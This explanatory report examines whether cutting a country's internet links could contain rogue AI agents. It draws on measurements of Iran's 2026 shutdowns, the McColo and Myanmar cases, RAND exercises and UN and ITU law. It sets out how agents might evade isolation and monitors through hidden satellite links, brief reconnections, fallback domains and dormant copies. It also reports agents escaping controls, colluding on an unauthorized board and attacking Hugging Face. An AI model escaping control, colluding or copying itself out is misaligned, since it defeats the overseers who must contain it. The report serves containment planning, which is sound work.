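Tests from inside a country come closest to what users experience. Volunteers use an app from the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) to check whether websites and messaging services work on their own connections. The app needs a working connection to send its results, so a total blackout shows up only as missing results. Volunteers also take a risk. IODA does not measure Iran's domestic network because the authorities would treat the necessary tests inside the country as sedition.

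### Three sets of data on Iran's 2026 shutdowns

Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, of Carleton University in Canada, compared three of these signals to see where they disagreed. They used:

- 178 daily Censys scans from 1 January to 30 June 2026, with 9–11 January missing;
- RIPE RIS routing snapshots from the shutdowns of 2019, 2022 and 2026;
- their own probes from five cities, which tested one fixed address in each announced Iranian prefix, 4,417 addresses in all.

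The probes ran 169 times between 7 and 25 April, and about twice a day in a longer campaign that lasted through the reopening on 26 May. As a control, the researchers counted machines in Turkey, where there was no shutdown. Turkey's count stayed between about 1.3 and 1.5 million, so changes in Censys's methods can't explain the change in Iran's count.

The routing data barely moved in either 2026 shutdown, because Iran was null-routing traffic instead of withdrawing routes.

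The scans clearly recorded both shutdowns. Censys listed about 935,000 Iranian machines in early January and about 19,000 on 24 January. After a partial reopening, the count rose to more than 3 million, then fell to between 10,000 and 11,000 in late March and early April. Because of the 72-hour delay, the raw count could mislead for a day or two. On 1 March, Censys still listed 3.4 million machines, but only 30,000 were responding.

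In April, the researchers' probes from five cities got no reply from 96.5% to 97.4% of the prefixes, depending on the city. Such close agreement between distant cities over 18 days fits a single block at Iran's gateway better than many local faults. On 26 May, within about 18 hours, the same roughly 430 prefixes began to answer probes from all five cities.

When Iran reopened, the share of prefixes that answered rose from about 2% to only about 10.5%, so nearly nine in ten test addresses still did not answer. Some were probably still blocked, and others may never have had a machine that would answer. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that 97% of Iran's connections had been cut. The researchers began probing in April and have no figure from before the shutdown, so they rely on the sudden change instead of the percentage.

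The reopening itself looked very different from one signal to another:

| What the signal counted | Reading after 26 May |
|---|---|
| Share of Iran's allocated prefixes announced | 86%, unchanged |
| "Network capacity" compared with before the disruption, according to some monitoring services | 86% |
| Traffic compared with before 8 January, in Kentik's data | About 60% by 28 May |
| Share of the Carleton test addresses that answered | About 10.5% |
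| Machines in Censys scans compared with early January | 61% on 27 May, 357% on 30 June |

The second and third figures come from Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026), which argues that Iran reopened its gateways partly so that automated monitors would report a recovery, while keeping bandwidth low. The evidence of intent is thin. Traffic rose from 39% to about 60% of its old level in under two days, and the state carrier's chief executive had said recovery would take several days. But a government that wanted to appear connected could exploit the gap between the two figures.

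### Three million machines that did not exist

The last row of the table puzzled the Carleton researchers because it implied that Iran had more than three times as many reachable machines after a shutdown as before it. The same thing had happened after the January shutdown, when the count reached about 3.6 times normal. Censys was finding about three times as many machines per block of 256 addresses, in roughly the same blocks, so the extra machines did not come from new networks.

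About 89% of the machines listed after each reopening appeared to answer on UDP port 5353, which devices on a local network use to find one another, but all of these answers were empty. To investigate, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka sent a standard request for a list of services to all 256 addresses in each of 20 affected blocks.

When tested from four of the five cities, about 93% of the addresses replied. The replies were identical, 46 bytes long and showed no services. Replies also came from at least 31 of the 39 tested addresses ending in 0 or 255, which the researchers say cannot belong to individual machines. When the researchers asked for a random name that did not exist, nothing answered, and websites responded at only about 2% of the same addresses. They concluded that equipment at Iran's gateway was producing the replies itself. The number of real services, such as websites, was about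 the same as in January.

These false replies also appeared while the country was shut off. The Censys count jumped to 81,000 on 17 March, and most of the extra machines seemed to be at universities. In the four networks behind the jump, empty replies had grown from about 4,500 to 35,700 in two days, while real services stayed in the low hundreds. The count rose again from about 11,000 on 6 April to 73,000 on 19 May, mostly because of empty replies. A monitor relying on scans would have reported two leaks, the second resembling a slow reopening. But the share of prefixes that answered probes stayed at about 2%.

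Nobody has shown that Iran meant to mislead anyone, and the replies may be a side effect of its filters. Still, they show that a national gateway can imitate millions of working machines. A gateway could more easily make a connected country look offline, by discarding unexpected packets from abroad while letting the country's own machines open connections outwards.

### Networks that seemed to survive

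Some machines kept responding during the most severe part of the second shutdown. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka listed those that Censys found on at least 12 of 14 days between 22 March and 6 April. They then used routing data to check whether the paths to those machines' networks crossed either of Iran's two gateway carriers, TIC and IPM.

| Network | Persistent machines | Paths that crossed an Iranian gateway |
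|---|---|---|
| MCCI, mobile operator | 2,484 | 100% |
| HostIran, hosting company | 1,228 | 100% |
| ArvanCloud, content delivery | 1,024 | 2% |
| SabaIdea, video company | 779 | 77% |
| SGHL1, listed as Iranian | 512 | 0% |

The machines at MCCI and HostIran really did remain reachable through the gateway, as did smaller numbers at the state carriers, including 186 in TIC's own network. A coalition would count each of these machines as a leak until someone identified it.

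ArvanCloud's machines only appeared to have stayed reachable in Iran. The company announces the same addresses from sites in several countries, so a probe from Frankfurt could get an answer without any packet reaching Iran. SabaIdea's results were mixed, because CDN77 carried some of its prefixes past the gateway.

A monitor that took ArvanCloud's replies at face value would report a leak that did not exist. Heywood and Martins (2026) may have made a similar mistake in *Iran's internet has collapsed twice this year. Here's what we measured*. They work for IPinfo, which sells IP address data and pings the whole internet once a week. In mid-April, one of Arvan's networks was responding at about 103% of its earlier level, and they suggested this fitted Iran's scheme of privileged access. The Carleton routing data suggest a simpler explanation, though the two teams may not have examined the same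 Arvan network.

Heywood and Martins also found Shiraz University at 135% of its earlier level. The false replies on port 5353 can't directly explain this, because IPinfo used ordinary pings. The cause could be privileged access or another artefact.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous for a coalition. If a foreign hosting company ran a private line into a data centre in the haven and announced the data centre's addresses from abroad, the routing data would show no haven network on the path. A monitor following the Carleton method would classify the machines as foreign, ignore them, and report a successful cut while the agents still had a fast connection.

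Timing the replies could catch some of these cases. Light in fibre takes nearly 40 milliseconds to travel from Frankfurt to Tehran and back, so a reply that reaches Frankfurt in two milliseconds must come from somewhere nearer. But if a machine in Frankfurt answered the probe itself and forwarded other traffic to Tehran, the reply would look local and the timing would not reveal the link.

### The shutdown that routing monitors could miss

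Iran also kept its routes up during its June 2025 shutdown. Miaan Group calls this a stealth blackout because monitors that relied on routing or ping data did not detect it immediately. That description is fair for routing data but exaggerated for pings, since the same report shows IODA's ping measurements starting to drop at about 12:50 UTC on 18 June, within about an hour of the drop in Cloudflare's.

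A monitor can also miss a shutdown or a reconnection if it takes readings too rarely. The Carleton study uses one Censys scan a month for 2025, taken on the 15th, so the June shutdown fell entirely between two scans. Even a daily scan would probably have missed the 40-minute reconnection of March 2026.

Testing services directly can reveal outages that don't show up in routing data. Cui's *When Networks Stay Up, But Services Disappear* describes how researchers at Tsinghua University in China tested services hosted in Iran in random order, so that each short period gave a fair sample of the country. Name servers and VPN services became unreachable first, followed by websites, email and file transfer. Some networks went down earlier or came back later than others.

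Relying on a single server to judge whether a country is offline can be misleading. Anonymous and colleagues rented one inside Iran for their censorship tests and lost contact with it early in the afternoon of 18 June, UTC. Cloudflare recorded a partial recovery from 21 June, but the server stayed unreachable until 25 June. From that server alone, they could have concluded that the whole country was still offline up to four days after some networks had begun to return.

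Even at the height of this shutdown, Psiphon had 1.5 million users in Iran. Iranians could also reach GitHub, a site for sharing computer code, at a government-approved address, and they used it to exchange messages about the blackout. The measurements correctly showed that international traffic had collapsed, but a program could still have sent text abroad.

### Checking a host that wants to deceive

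Iran's government was open about its shutdowns, but a haven trying to protect AI agents could hide the links it had kept. The methods above are poorly suited to finding hidden links.

Private satellite terminals are the hardest to detect from network data, because a dish normally uses an address that belongs to the satellite company. Aceto and colleagues describe satellite links as virtually invisible to the tools they and others used to monitor Iran. Madory reports that in November 2025 a United Nations radio board asked Iran to find and deactivate unauthorised Starlink terminals "to the extent possible". That wording suggests that even a government with police on the ground could not be expected to find them all. A coalition would need location records from every satellite operator that covers the haven, including those based outside the coalition.

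A link through a neighbour is nearly as well hidden, since the traffic can use the neighbour's IP addresses. To find it, the neighbour's carriers would have to open their records, and inspectors would probably have to trace the cables and radio links near the border. Traffic totals alone would not be enough. If the neighbour normally exchanges several terabits per second with the world, an extra gigabit per second from the haven would be indistinguishable from ordinary hourly variation.

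Monitors can also miss small amounts of traffic on connections they already know about. From 13 January 2026, Madory saw a daily rise and fall in traffic to TIC's own addresses, which normally receive little. He thought the gateway was relaying data for approved users. Outsiders could tell that some people were online, but not who or how many.

Before the cut, a coalition could rent servers in the haven and program each one to keep trying to connect to the outside. Suppose it rents 100, chosen at random, and none gets through. If 3% of all the haven's servers still had a connection, the chance that all 100 would fail is about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰), so the coalition could be fairly confident that the true share was below 3%. In a haven with 10,000 servers, almost 300 could still be online. The haven might also recognise the rented servers and disconnect only those.

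The same arithmetic applies to probes, scans and traffic counts. A large sample can show that nearly all users are offline, as several independent samples did for Iran. To show that no link remains, inspectors inside the haven would have to examine every possible link, including undeclared cables and dishes. They would need access to its carriers, data centres and border crossings, and a government that allowed this would probably be cooperating already, so there would be little need to disconnect it.

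Evidence from outside the network can sometimes reveal a surviving link. ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) found that networks of approved Iranian accounts kept posting steadily on X while most of the country was offline. A coalition could similarly watch the rogue agents' known accounts, payments and foreign servers. New activity might come from a connection the coalition had missed or from a copy of an agent already abroad. If the activity stopped, the agents might only be waiting.

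## Would isolation contain rogue AI agents?

A complete cut would protect the rest of the world from agents that exist only inside the country, for as long as the cut held. It would not stop the agents from running there, and it would do little about copies that had already reached computers abroad. Outsiders would more likely achieve a partial cut, which could reduce attacks and cause delays but might still let a copy out. In the closest comparable cases, spammers, scammers and state hackers were set back for weeks or months and then found workarounds.

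### What agents need a foreign link for

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI depends on: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. An AI would need all five to operate globally, but could survive in one region with only some of them. Isolating a haven removes only the network connections that cross its border.

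The table shows how three kinds of cut would affect five uses of a foreign link, assuming that all the agents are in the haven and nobody carries data out by hand.

| Use of the link | Complete cut | 98% cut | Link throttled to 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the model abroad | Stopped | Possible in minutes or hours | About three months for one terabyte |
| Renting computers abroad | No new rentals, though prepaid machines keep running | Possible | Possible |
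| Earning and moving money | Foreign income stops, domestic income continues | Possible | Possible for work that uses little data |
| Attacking foreign systems | No live control, but planted software can still act | Possible | Break-ins possible, bulk theft very slow |
| Coordinating with helpers or hacked machines | Stopped | Possible | Possible |

A 98% cut could leave 2% of the country's total capacity, or it could disconnect 98% of the machines completely. In the first case, a program that could use all the remaining capacity might still send a large model abroad within minutes. In the second, an agent on a single server has a 2% chance of still being online, and an agent with copies on 100 servers chosen at random has an 87% chance that at least one of them is (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Servers in the same data centre would tend to lose service together, which lowers that chance, but an agent could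 search the domestic network for a machine that still had a connection.

To copy itself abroad, the agent also needs machines there that are powerful enough to run a large model. It must already have rented or broken into them, or have help from someone who owns them. A complete cut would prevent new arrangements, and would stop the agent from renewing existing rentals unless a program or a person outside the haven could pay for them.

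Money is harder to contain than the table suggests. An agent could no longer sell its services to customers abroad, but it could still work for businesses inside the haven. Anyone abroad who held the keys to its cryptocurrency could still spend it.

Most break-ins need a live connection, because the attacker sends a command, reads the response and decides what to do next. A complete cut would stop these break-ins, but it would not stop software that an agent had already planted in a foreign power company and set to act on a certain date or if it lost contact with the haven. Throttling would do little against floods of junk traffic, which usually come from hacked machines around the world and need only a short command to start.

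### Agents that are already abroad

If copies of an agent have already left the haven, the value of a cut depends on what they still rely on there. A small program abroad that sends every difficult question to a large model in the haven would lose most of its ability. A complete copy with its own computers and income could keep renting machines and making more copies. It would lose only contact with the copies in the haven, and so could no longer move back there to avoid police raids.

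AI agents in an isolated country could still write malware, plan, earn money and improve their software. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that once dangerous systems have been trained, governments would need to control their operation. Cutting the country's network connections does not give outsiders that control. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before eliminating the threat would bring back the original danger, and that an AI might hide dormant copies of itself on many devices in the meantime.

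A coalition would therefore want to act before any copy got out, and might have very little time. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their intended controls and worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

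The incident shows that agents can coordinate in large numbers and reach outside systems from an environment that people believed was closed. A day's warning may be enough for a company that can pause its own agents, but several governments could rarely agree to cut a country off and instruct dozens of carriers in that time.

### RAND's analysis of a global shutdown

Vermeer's November 2025 RAND paper is the most direct analysis of network shutdown as a response to rogue AI. Vermeer examines whether the United States could shut down the whole internet, alone and at short notice, to stop an AI that had spread or was about to spread worldwide, and considers what each of three methods would require.

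| Method | What would have to be true | How this changes for one haven |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw routes | The United States controls nearly all the largest carriers at once, they can stop routing quickly, and the AI can't build fast routes through smaller networks | Fewer carriers matter, but small carriers and neighbours matter more |
| Disable the domain name system | The United States can shut all 13 root servers, saved records don't fill the gap, and the AI needs names to find its way | The AI can still use stored numeric addresses |
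| Disconnect exchange points and cables | Nearly every government agrees, and thousands of people act at hundreds of sites | A haven may have only a few cables, though satellites remain |

Vermeer most doubts the assumptions about the AI. A capable system might configure its own routes through networks it controlled, and it could bypass domain names. Physical disconnection is more thorough but infeasible globally, because there are over 1,000 exchange points, more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many private links between large companies. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic without stopping all of it.

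Even if the routing shutdown worked, it "would contain, but not eradicate, the rogue AI". People would still have to find and remove the AI by other means, and organise that work without the internet.

Vermeer deliberately leaves out more localised measures, such as separating one network from others or cutting power to a data centre, so the paper's pessimistic conclusions do not apply directly to a single haven. The physical objection is much weaker for a haven, because cutting off a country with three cables is far easier than cutting all 600 worldwide. The coalition would also keep its own internet and could use it to hunt for copies abroad. But the finding about eradication still applies in full, and eradication would be harder in a haven. After a global shutdown, governments could at least send people to the data centres on their own soil, but a coalition could not send people to those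 in the haven.

RAND also ran four two-hour exercises on a crisis of this kind, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). There were about 50 participants, roughly a third of them current or former US officials. The participants played senior national security advisers after a cyberattack that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread through computer systems worldwide.

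Participants wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks if a rogue AI was spreading, but to mobilise against China if it was to blame, and they recognised that they could not do both. Isolating possibly compromised data centres was one of the few steps they would take in either case. But they thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down affected systems, and many doubted that any response could succeed once the agents had spread so far.

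The exercises are evidence of what officials and analysts would want to do, but they did not test whether a network cut works. They also suggest that attribution could delay a cut. Before disconnecting a country, a coalition would have to establish that it was the haven where the agents were running, and not another victim whose hacked machines they were using.

### McColo and the recovery of spam

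The best-measured case of disconnecting a harmful host is McColo, a Californian hosting company. Its customers included the operators of several botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. On 11 November 2008, after researchers presented evidence of this, its two internet providers, Hurricane Electric and Global Crossing, stopped carrying its traffic. The infected computers around the world kept running but could no longer receive commands. If a haven were completely cut off, machines abroad that an agent had hacked from there would be in much the same position.

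Spam fell as soon as McColo was shut down. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* puts the drop at about 60%, while other reports ranged from 5% to 90%, probably because some counted only messages that passed the first filters. The lost spam was also easy to block. Light Blue Touchpaper's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (2009) examines one British provider, which had been rejecting up to 900,000 messages a day because they were sent to addresses that did not exist. After the shutdown, it rejected about 50,000. Users would therefore have noticed a smaller drop in spam than the total drop.

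Spam took months to recover. Four weeks after the cut, worldwide spam was at 62–63% of its earlier volume, according to Computerworld's *Spam levels climb as criminals replace crippled botnets*. eWeek's *Mega-D Botnet on the Comeback* reports that the controllers of one botnet, Mega-D, needed about three weeks to set up new servers. Google's data, described in *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009), show that spam was back to its old level by the second half of March 2009. Google's researchers thought spammers were building sturdier botnets, or using them below full capacity to avoid attention.

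Mori, Esquivel and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet*, found that the effect lasted longer in some places than others. Spam at a company in Tokyo stayed at about half its peak for more than four months, but at a site on a scientific research network it had almost recovered by April. Srizbi, the botnet they studied, never regained its position in their data, falling from 30–45% of the Tokyo company's spam before the cut to 2–8% in early 2009. The researchers believe that spammers moved to other botnets, so the cut did lasting damage to Srizbi but not to spamming as a whole.

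Even a brief reconnection can let operators move data and control elsewhere. On 15 November, McColo got back online through the Swedish carrier Telia, for no more than a few hours according to Spamhaus, or about 12 according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *McColo Briefly Returns, Hands Off Botnet Control*. McColo sent up to 15 megabytes per second to servers in Russia. At that speed, 12 hours would be enough to send about 650 gigabytes, enough for many AI models. The operators also told some of the infected computers in another botnet, Rustock, to take orders from a Russian server, so those machines no longer needed McColo.

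The second lapse involved Srizbi, whose creators had prepared for the loss of their servers. The Register's *Srizbi spam botnet in failed resurrection* (2008) explains that each infected computer generated a list of random-looking domain names and tried them until one connected. Researchers at the security company FireEye worked out the same names and bought them first. After some weeks FireEye could no longer afford to keep buying them, and the criminals registered a few. Some 100,000 infected machines could then reach new control servers in Estonia for about 13 hours, until somebody there took the servers offline.

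McColo was much easier to cut off than a haven would be, because it had two regular carriers, both willing to drop it, and no government to protect it. Even so, it found another carrier within four days. A rogue agent could prepare fallbacks at least as good as Srizbi's, and it would need only one short lapse in the isolation to send out a complete copy of itself.

### Thailand's cut to Myanmar's scam centres

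On 5 February 2025, Thailand cut off power, fuel and internet supplies to five border areas in Myanmar (Reuters, *Thailand cuts power, fuel and internet supply to parts of Myanmar*, 2025). The areas contained large compounds where criminal gangs, often using trafficked workers, defrauded people online. This case is closer to an imposed disconnection, because the Thai police had no authority in those areas and local militias worked with the gangs.

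Over the next month, Thai police counted 29.79% fewer call-centre scam cases than in the month before, according to The Nation's *Call centre scams significantly decrease a month after Thailand cuts power* (2025). The seven types of fraud that the article lists separately fell less, from a total of 29,724 cases to 24,439, or about 18%. Investment scams fell 27% and job scams 5%. The article does not explain how these figures fit with the 29.79% figure.

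The internet cut probably accounts for only part of the fall. Thailand stopped supplying electricity and fuel at the same time, and about 7,000 workers were sent home in the same crackdown, according to eNCA's *SpaceX says 'disabled' 2,500 Starlink devices at Myanmar scam centres*. Comparing two months also can't separate the cut's effect from ordinary variation.

The cut was never complete. Thai media reported that people could still get online along the border, and police had to shut down unregistered mobile towers transmitting into Myanmar. Some compounds were using Starlink before February, and interviews in Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?* indicate that its use grew as ordinary access disappeared. AFP (2025) found Starlink dishes on many compound roofs and rapid construction of new buildings. Starlink was Myanmar's largest internet provider every day from 3 July to 1 October,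 though that ranking also includes customers unconnected to scams.

In October, Starlink's owner, SpaceX, said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres. By 9 November Starlink had dropped to fourth place, according to Malay Mail (2025). Myanmar's army had been raiding one of the largest compounds since mid-October, so the disabled terminals may not explain the whole decline. Still, SpaceX probably closed more of the gap than Thailand could have alone.

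Many gangs moved. Thai police say some went from Myanmar to Cambodia, according to The Nation's *RTP alleges scammers move bases from Myanmar to Cambodia*. A United Nations analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) said of the region's raided centres that "none of the operations stopped". The UN estimates that online scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand between $88 billion and $114 billion in 2025, up from $18 billion to $37 billion in 2023, Thairath reports. The Thai cut did not stop the industry from growing, though these regional totals don't measure what effect it had. Scammers had to move staff and equipment, whereas an AI agent that still had a connection could move by copying files to a suitable machine.

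### North Korean and Iranian hackers

North Korea has two foreign internet suppliers and about a thousand public IP addresses, yet its hackers are among the world's most successful thieves. Their thefts need skill and patience but very little bandwidth. The FBI blamed them for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

Many of North Korea's hackers and IT workers operate from China and other countries, where they have ordinary internet access, so the attack may not have gone through North Korea's own thin connection. Fully cutting that connection would leave those people online, much as cutting off a haven would leave an agent's foreign copies online. It might make it harder for them to get orders from Pyongyang.

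Iran's blackouts are a better test, because they disconnected a country that had active hackers inside it. The group Infy, also called Prince of Persia, stopped maintaining its control servers on 8 January 2026, the day the first blackout began. The security company SafeBreach had never seen it do this, according to The Hacker News (2026). Infy was preparing new servers as the blackout ended, on 27 January according to KELA's *Iran's APTs and the U.S. Enterprise in 2026* (2026). SafeBreach took the pause as a sign that even government-affiliated units lacked the ability or the motivation to attack. Lack of ability is plausible, since the government had at first disconnected even its own supporters. But the hackers may have had other work during the protests.

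The evidence from the second blackout is mixed. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, judged that the blackout had temporarily slowed state hackers inside Iran, according to it-daily's *Cyberattacks after US-Israel offensive*. CTech reports that Unit 42 also thought Iran was less able to sustain complex operations for the time being. But the war could also explain this. Centripetal's *Pre-Positioned Access* notes that Iran had lost the three most senior officials in charge of its cyber and electronic warfare.

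Attacks on Iran's enemies continued anyway. Briefly's *Iran lashes out on the digital front as attacks go global* reports that about 60 groups, some of them pro-Russian, were active by early March, and that a coalition of them flooded 110 organisations with junk traffic in 149 attacks. Most of the activity Unit 42 saw was of low to medium severity. The group Handala did more damage. It claimed to have disrupted the American medical manufacturer Stryker and broken into the FBI director's personal email. PBS News describes Handala as independent of Tehran, while Unit 42 links it to Iran's intelligence ministry.

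There are several ways to explain how these attacks got past a blackout that had stopped about 99% of the country's traffic:

- Much of the activity came from outside Iran, by Unit 42's account.
- Handala had been using Starlink since mid-January, according to research by the security company Check Point that Centripetal cites.
- Iranian hackers had built control servers and data-wiping tools months before the war, according to an analysis cited by the security company Anomali.
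- Selected institutions kept unrestricted access at particular sites, as Filterwatch reports.

Nobody outside the groups can say how much each of these contributed. A coalition could remove the last one by leaving no lines open, but a rogue AI could use the other three. The Iranian case therefore suggests only that a blackout hampers unprepared attackers inside it.

### Is the delay worth having?

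The case for isolation is strongest when a coalition finds the agents early, before any copy has left the country, and when their model is too large to smuggle out easily. While the links were down, the agents would then be unable to break into foreign banks or hospitals. Companies could use that time to repair the flaws the agents had been exploiting, and cloud providers could look for accounts the agents had opened. Even temporary isolation would be useful. Spam took four months to recover after the hosting company McColo was disconnected, and a similar delay would give defenders time to do much of this work.

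Cutting a country off can also expose what the agents have built abroad. Hines (2008) reports in *McColo Shutdown Strands Tons of Zombies* that after McColo went offline, researchers found hundreds of thousands of infected computers still trying to reach their old controllers. Researchers might find an agent's hacked machines in the same way. Meanwhile, the haven's government would lose trade and services every day, and the coalition could offer to reconnect the country if it shut the agents down.

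Opponents of isolation can accept this and still object that the conditions are unlikely to hold. Agents that had operated for months before anyone traced them to the haven would probably have copies elsewhere. A coalition could not rule this out, and the cut might prompt the agents to activate any reserve copies. If even one neighbour or satellite company kept the country connected, the population would still suffer most of the harm from the cut, while the agents would keep the little bandwidth they needed.

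Isolation could also shield the agents from the coalition. CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?* suggests that Iran's blackout may have worked partly as a defence by making foreign intrusions less effective. If the coalition had hackers who could break into the haven's data centres and delete the agents, a complete cut would lock those hackers out. It would also end most remote surveillance of the agents. The coalition might do better to try deleting the agents before the cut, but a failed attempt would warn them to leave while they still had a connection.

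The two sides disagree mainly about what would happen during the delay. Gruetzemacher places network shutdown and denying the AI its computers at the middle of three levels of response. A coalition outside the country could attempt the shutdown but could not reach the computers. Unless the haven's government gave in, the coalition would have to keep the country disconnected indefinitely, use force, or reconnect it after its AI agents had spent the whole time preparing for reconnection.

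## Who has the legal authority to sever a state's communications?

Only the UN Security Council can order every country to cut its links to another, and it has never ordered a state's internet cut. Without a Council order, a government can usually close the links at its own end, but it has no general right to close another country's links. A coalition could therefore act lawfully and still leave the target country connected through countries that refused to join.

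| Route | Who may act | Against whom | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order under the UN Charter | The Security Council | Any state | One permanent member can protect the haven |
| Suspension of service under telecoms treaties | Each state, for its own service | Traffic to, from or through the haven | Other countries' links stay open |
| National orders and sanctions | Each government, under its own law | Its own companies, and foreign ones that need its banks or customers | Foreign law may forbid companies to obey |
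| Countermeasures | A state that the haven has wronged | The haven alone | A haven that cannot stop the agents may have done nothing wrong |
| Cutting cables at sea | States at war | The enemy's links | A coalition would normally be at peace |

### What the Security Council can order

Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Security Council order states to cut off a country's communications. The Council must first find, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Under Article 40, it can call on the country to take provisional measures, such as shutting down the rogue AI agents. Article 41 lets it order measures short of armed force, including the interruption of "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". The text dates from 1945, but "other means of communication" is broad enough to include the internet.

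Such a decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) votes against it. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. A permanent member can veto measures against itself, because the rule that a party to a dispute must abstain does not apply to decisions under Chapter VII.

Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Article 48 lets the Council assign the work to all members or only some, so it could instruct just the countries where the non-cooperating country's links end. Under Article 103, Charter obligations take priority over those in other treaties, so a neighbour could not use a treaty promising to carry that country's traffic as grounds for refusing.

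A Security Council order would bind governments, which would then have to instruct their carriers. Some governments already have laws for this. The United States' UN Participation Act of 1945 lets the president prohibit communications with a foreign country when the Council calls for it, even if other American laws conflict. Britain's United Nations Act of 1946 lets ministers apply Article 41 measures without a new act of parliament.

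### Could rogue AI agents be a threat to the peace?

The UN Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace, and the Security Council has used the term broadly. The closest precedents concern governments that sheltered dangerous people. In resolution 748 (1992), the Council found that Libya's failure to respond to its demands over the bombing of two airliners was a threat to the peace. In resolution 1267 (1999), it found the same of the Taliban's failure to meet the Council's demands, which included an end to sheltering terrorists. A state that hosted AI agents attacking other countries and ignored a Council demand to shut them down would fit this pattern well.

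A haven that wanted to comply but lacked the means fits it less well. However, a threat to the peace does not have to be anyone's fault. In Resolution 2177 (2014), the Security Council called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. The Council also asked states to lift border restrictions that were isolating the affected countries, so a haven's supporters could cite the resolution too.

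The harder questions are about evidence and votes. Council members would want proof that the agents were in the haven, that nobody controlled them, and that they could do serious harm abroad. The Council can act on a "threat" before any harm occurs, but the case would be weaker if the agents had not yet attacked anyone. Any one permanent member could also protect the haven with a veto. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea, although the sanctions themselves remained in force. No state can veto a General Assembly resolution, but the Assembly can only recommend that states cut their links.

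### Southern Rhodesia, 1970

The Council came closest to using its power over communications against Southern Rhodesia, a British colony whose white minority government had declared independence in 1965. By March 1970, when the regime declared itself a republic, the Council had imposed broad trade sanctions.

On 17 March, African and Asian members proposed a resolution that would have gone much further. It would have required all governments to cut their remaining links with Rhodesia, including post, radio and telecommunications, The Hindu reported. Nine members voted for it, Britain and the United States voted against, and four abstained, according to *U.N. Security Council Action with Regard to Southern Rhodesia* (1970). Nine votes would have been enough to pass the resolution without the two vetoes.

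This was the first veto the United States cast, but it is weak evidence of the US position on cutting communications. The same draft condemned Britain for not using force to overthrow the regime, which gave both Britain and its ally enough reason to vote against it.

The next day the UN Security Council adopted a milder text, resolution 277 (1970), by 14 votes to none, with Spain abstaining. It ordered members to sever diplomatic, trade and military relations with the Rhodesian regime and to interrupt transport to and from the territory. It did not order them to interrupt communications, but only requested "all possible further action under Article 41", without excluding any measure listed there. A government could cite that request if it chose to close its telephone lines to Rhodesia, but it was not obliged to close them.

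The resolution also asked UN members to suspend any membership the regime held in the UN's specialised agencies. One of these agencies is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which oversees the main telecoms treaties. Suspension would have kept the regime out of meetings, but it would not have disconnected any telephones.

Even the measures that the Council did order were poorly enforced. In Resolution 277, the Council complained that South Africa and Portugal, which then ruled neighbouring Mozambique, were still helping the Rhodesian regime, though both were UN members and bound by its decisions. A haven with two such neighbours would probably stay online whatever the Council decided.

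The sanctions also hurt Zambia, a neighbour that supported them. The UN Security Council's *Fifteen Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1970), the record of the debate, lists Zambia among the members present. Resolution 277 asked states to give Zambia more help with economic problems the sanctions might cause. Article 50 of the Charter lets any country with such problems consult the Council, and a neighbour whose own internet traffic passed through a haven could do so.

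Later Council sanctions on countries such as Iraq, Libya, Yugoslavia and North Korea restricted trade, flights, weapons or money. No resolution has ordered members to cut a state's internet connection.

### Suspending service under the ITU's rules

The ITU Constitution, a treaty that nearly every country has joined, defines telecommunication as any transmission of signals by wire, radio, optical or other electromagnetic systems. This covers internet traffic whether it travels by cable or satellite. Three of its articles bear directly on a disconnection:

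| Article | What it provides | Notice required |
|---|---|---|
| 34(1) | A state may stop a private telegram that appears dangerous to its security or breaks its laws | Immediate notice to the office that sent it, unless the notice itself appears dangerous |
| 34(2) | A state may cut off other private telecommunications on the same grounds | None stated |
| 35 | A state may suspend its international service, wholly or in part | Immediate notice to every other member, through the ITU's Secretary-General |
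| 38 | A state must safeguard the channels within its jurisdiction and maintain the sections it controls | None |

Article 35 is the most useful to a coalition. It lets a state suspend outgoing, incoming and transit traffic "only for certain relations", which means with particular countries. Each coalition member could therefore stop exchanging traffic with the haven and stop carrying the haven's traffic to others, even if the haven had broken no rule. The member would not have to warn anyone beforehand, because the treaty requires only immediate notice of the suspension. This could matter a great deal if a warning would prompt the agents to copy themselves abroad.

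Article 34 is narrower because it applies only to private telecommunications. It would not justify stopping messages from the haven's head of state, ministers, diplomats or military commanders, which the treaty classes as government telecommunications.

Neither Article 34 nor Article 35 creates a power to disconnect another country. Article 34 lets a state stop communications under its own law to protect its own security. Article 35 lets "each Member State" suspend the service, but France, for example, could not use it to stop traffic between the haven and China. If China kept its links open, it would be following Article 38, which calls for rapid and uninterrupted international traffic.

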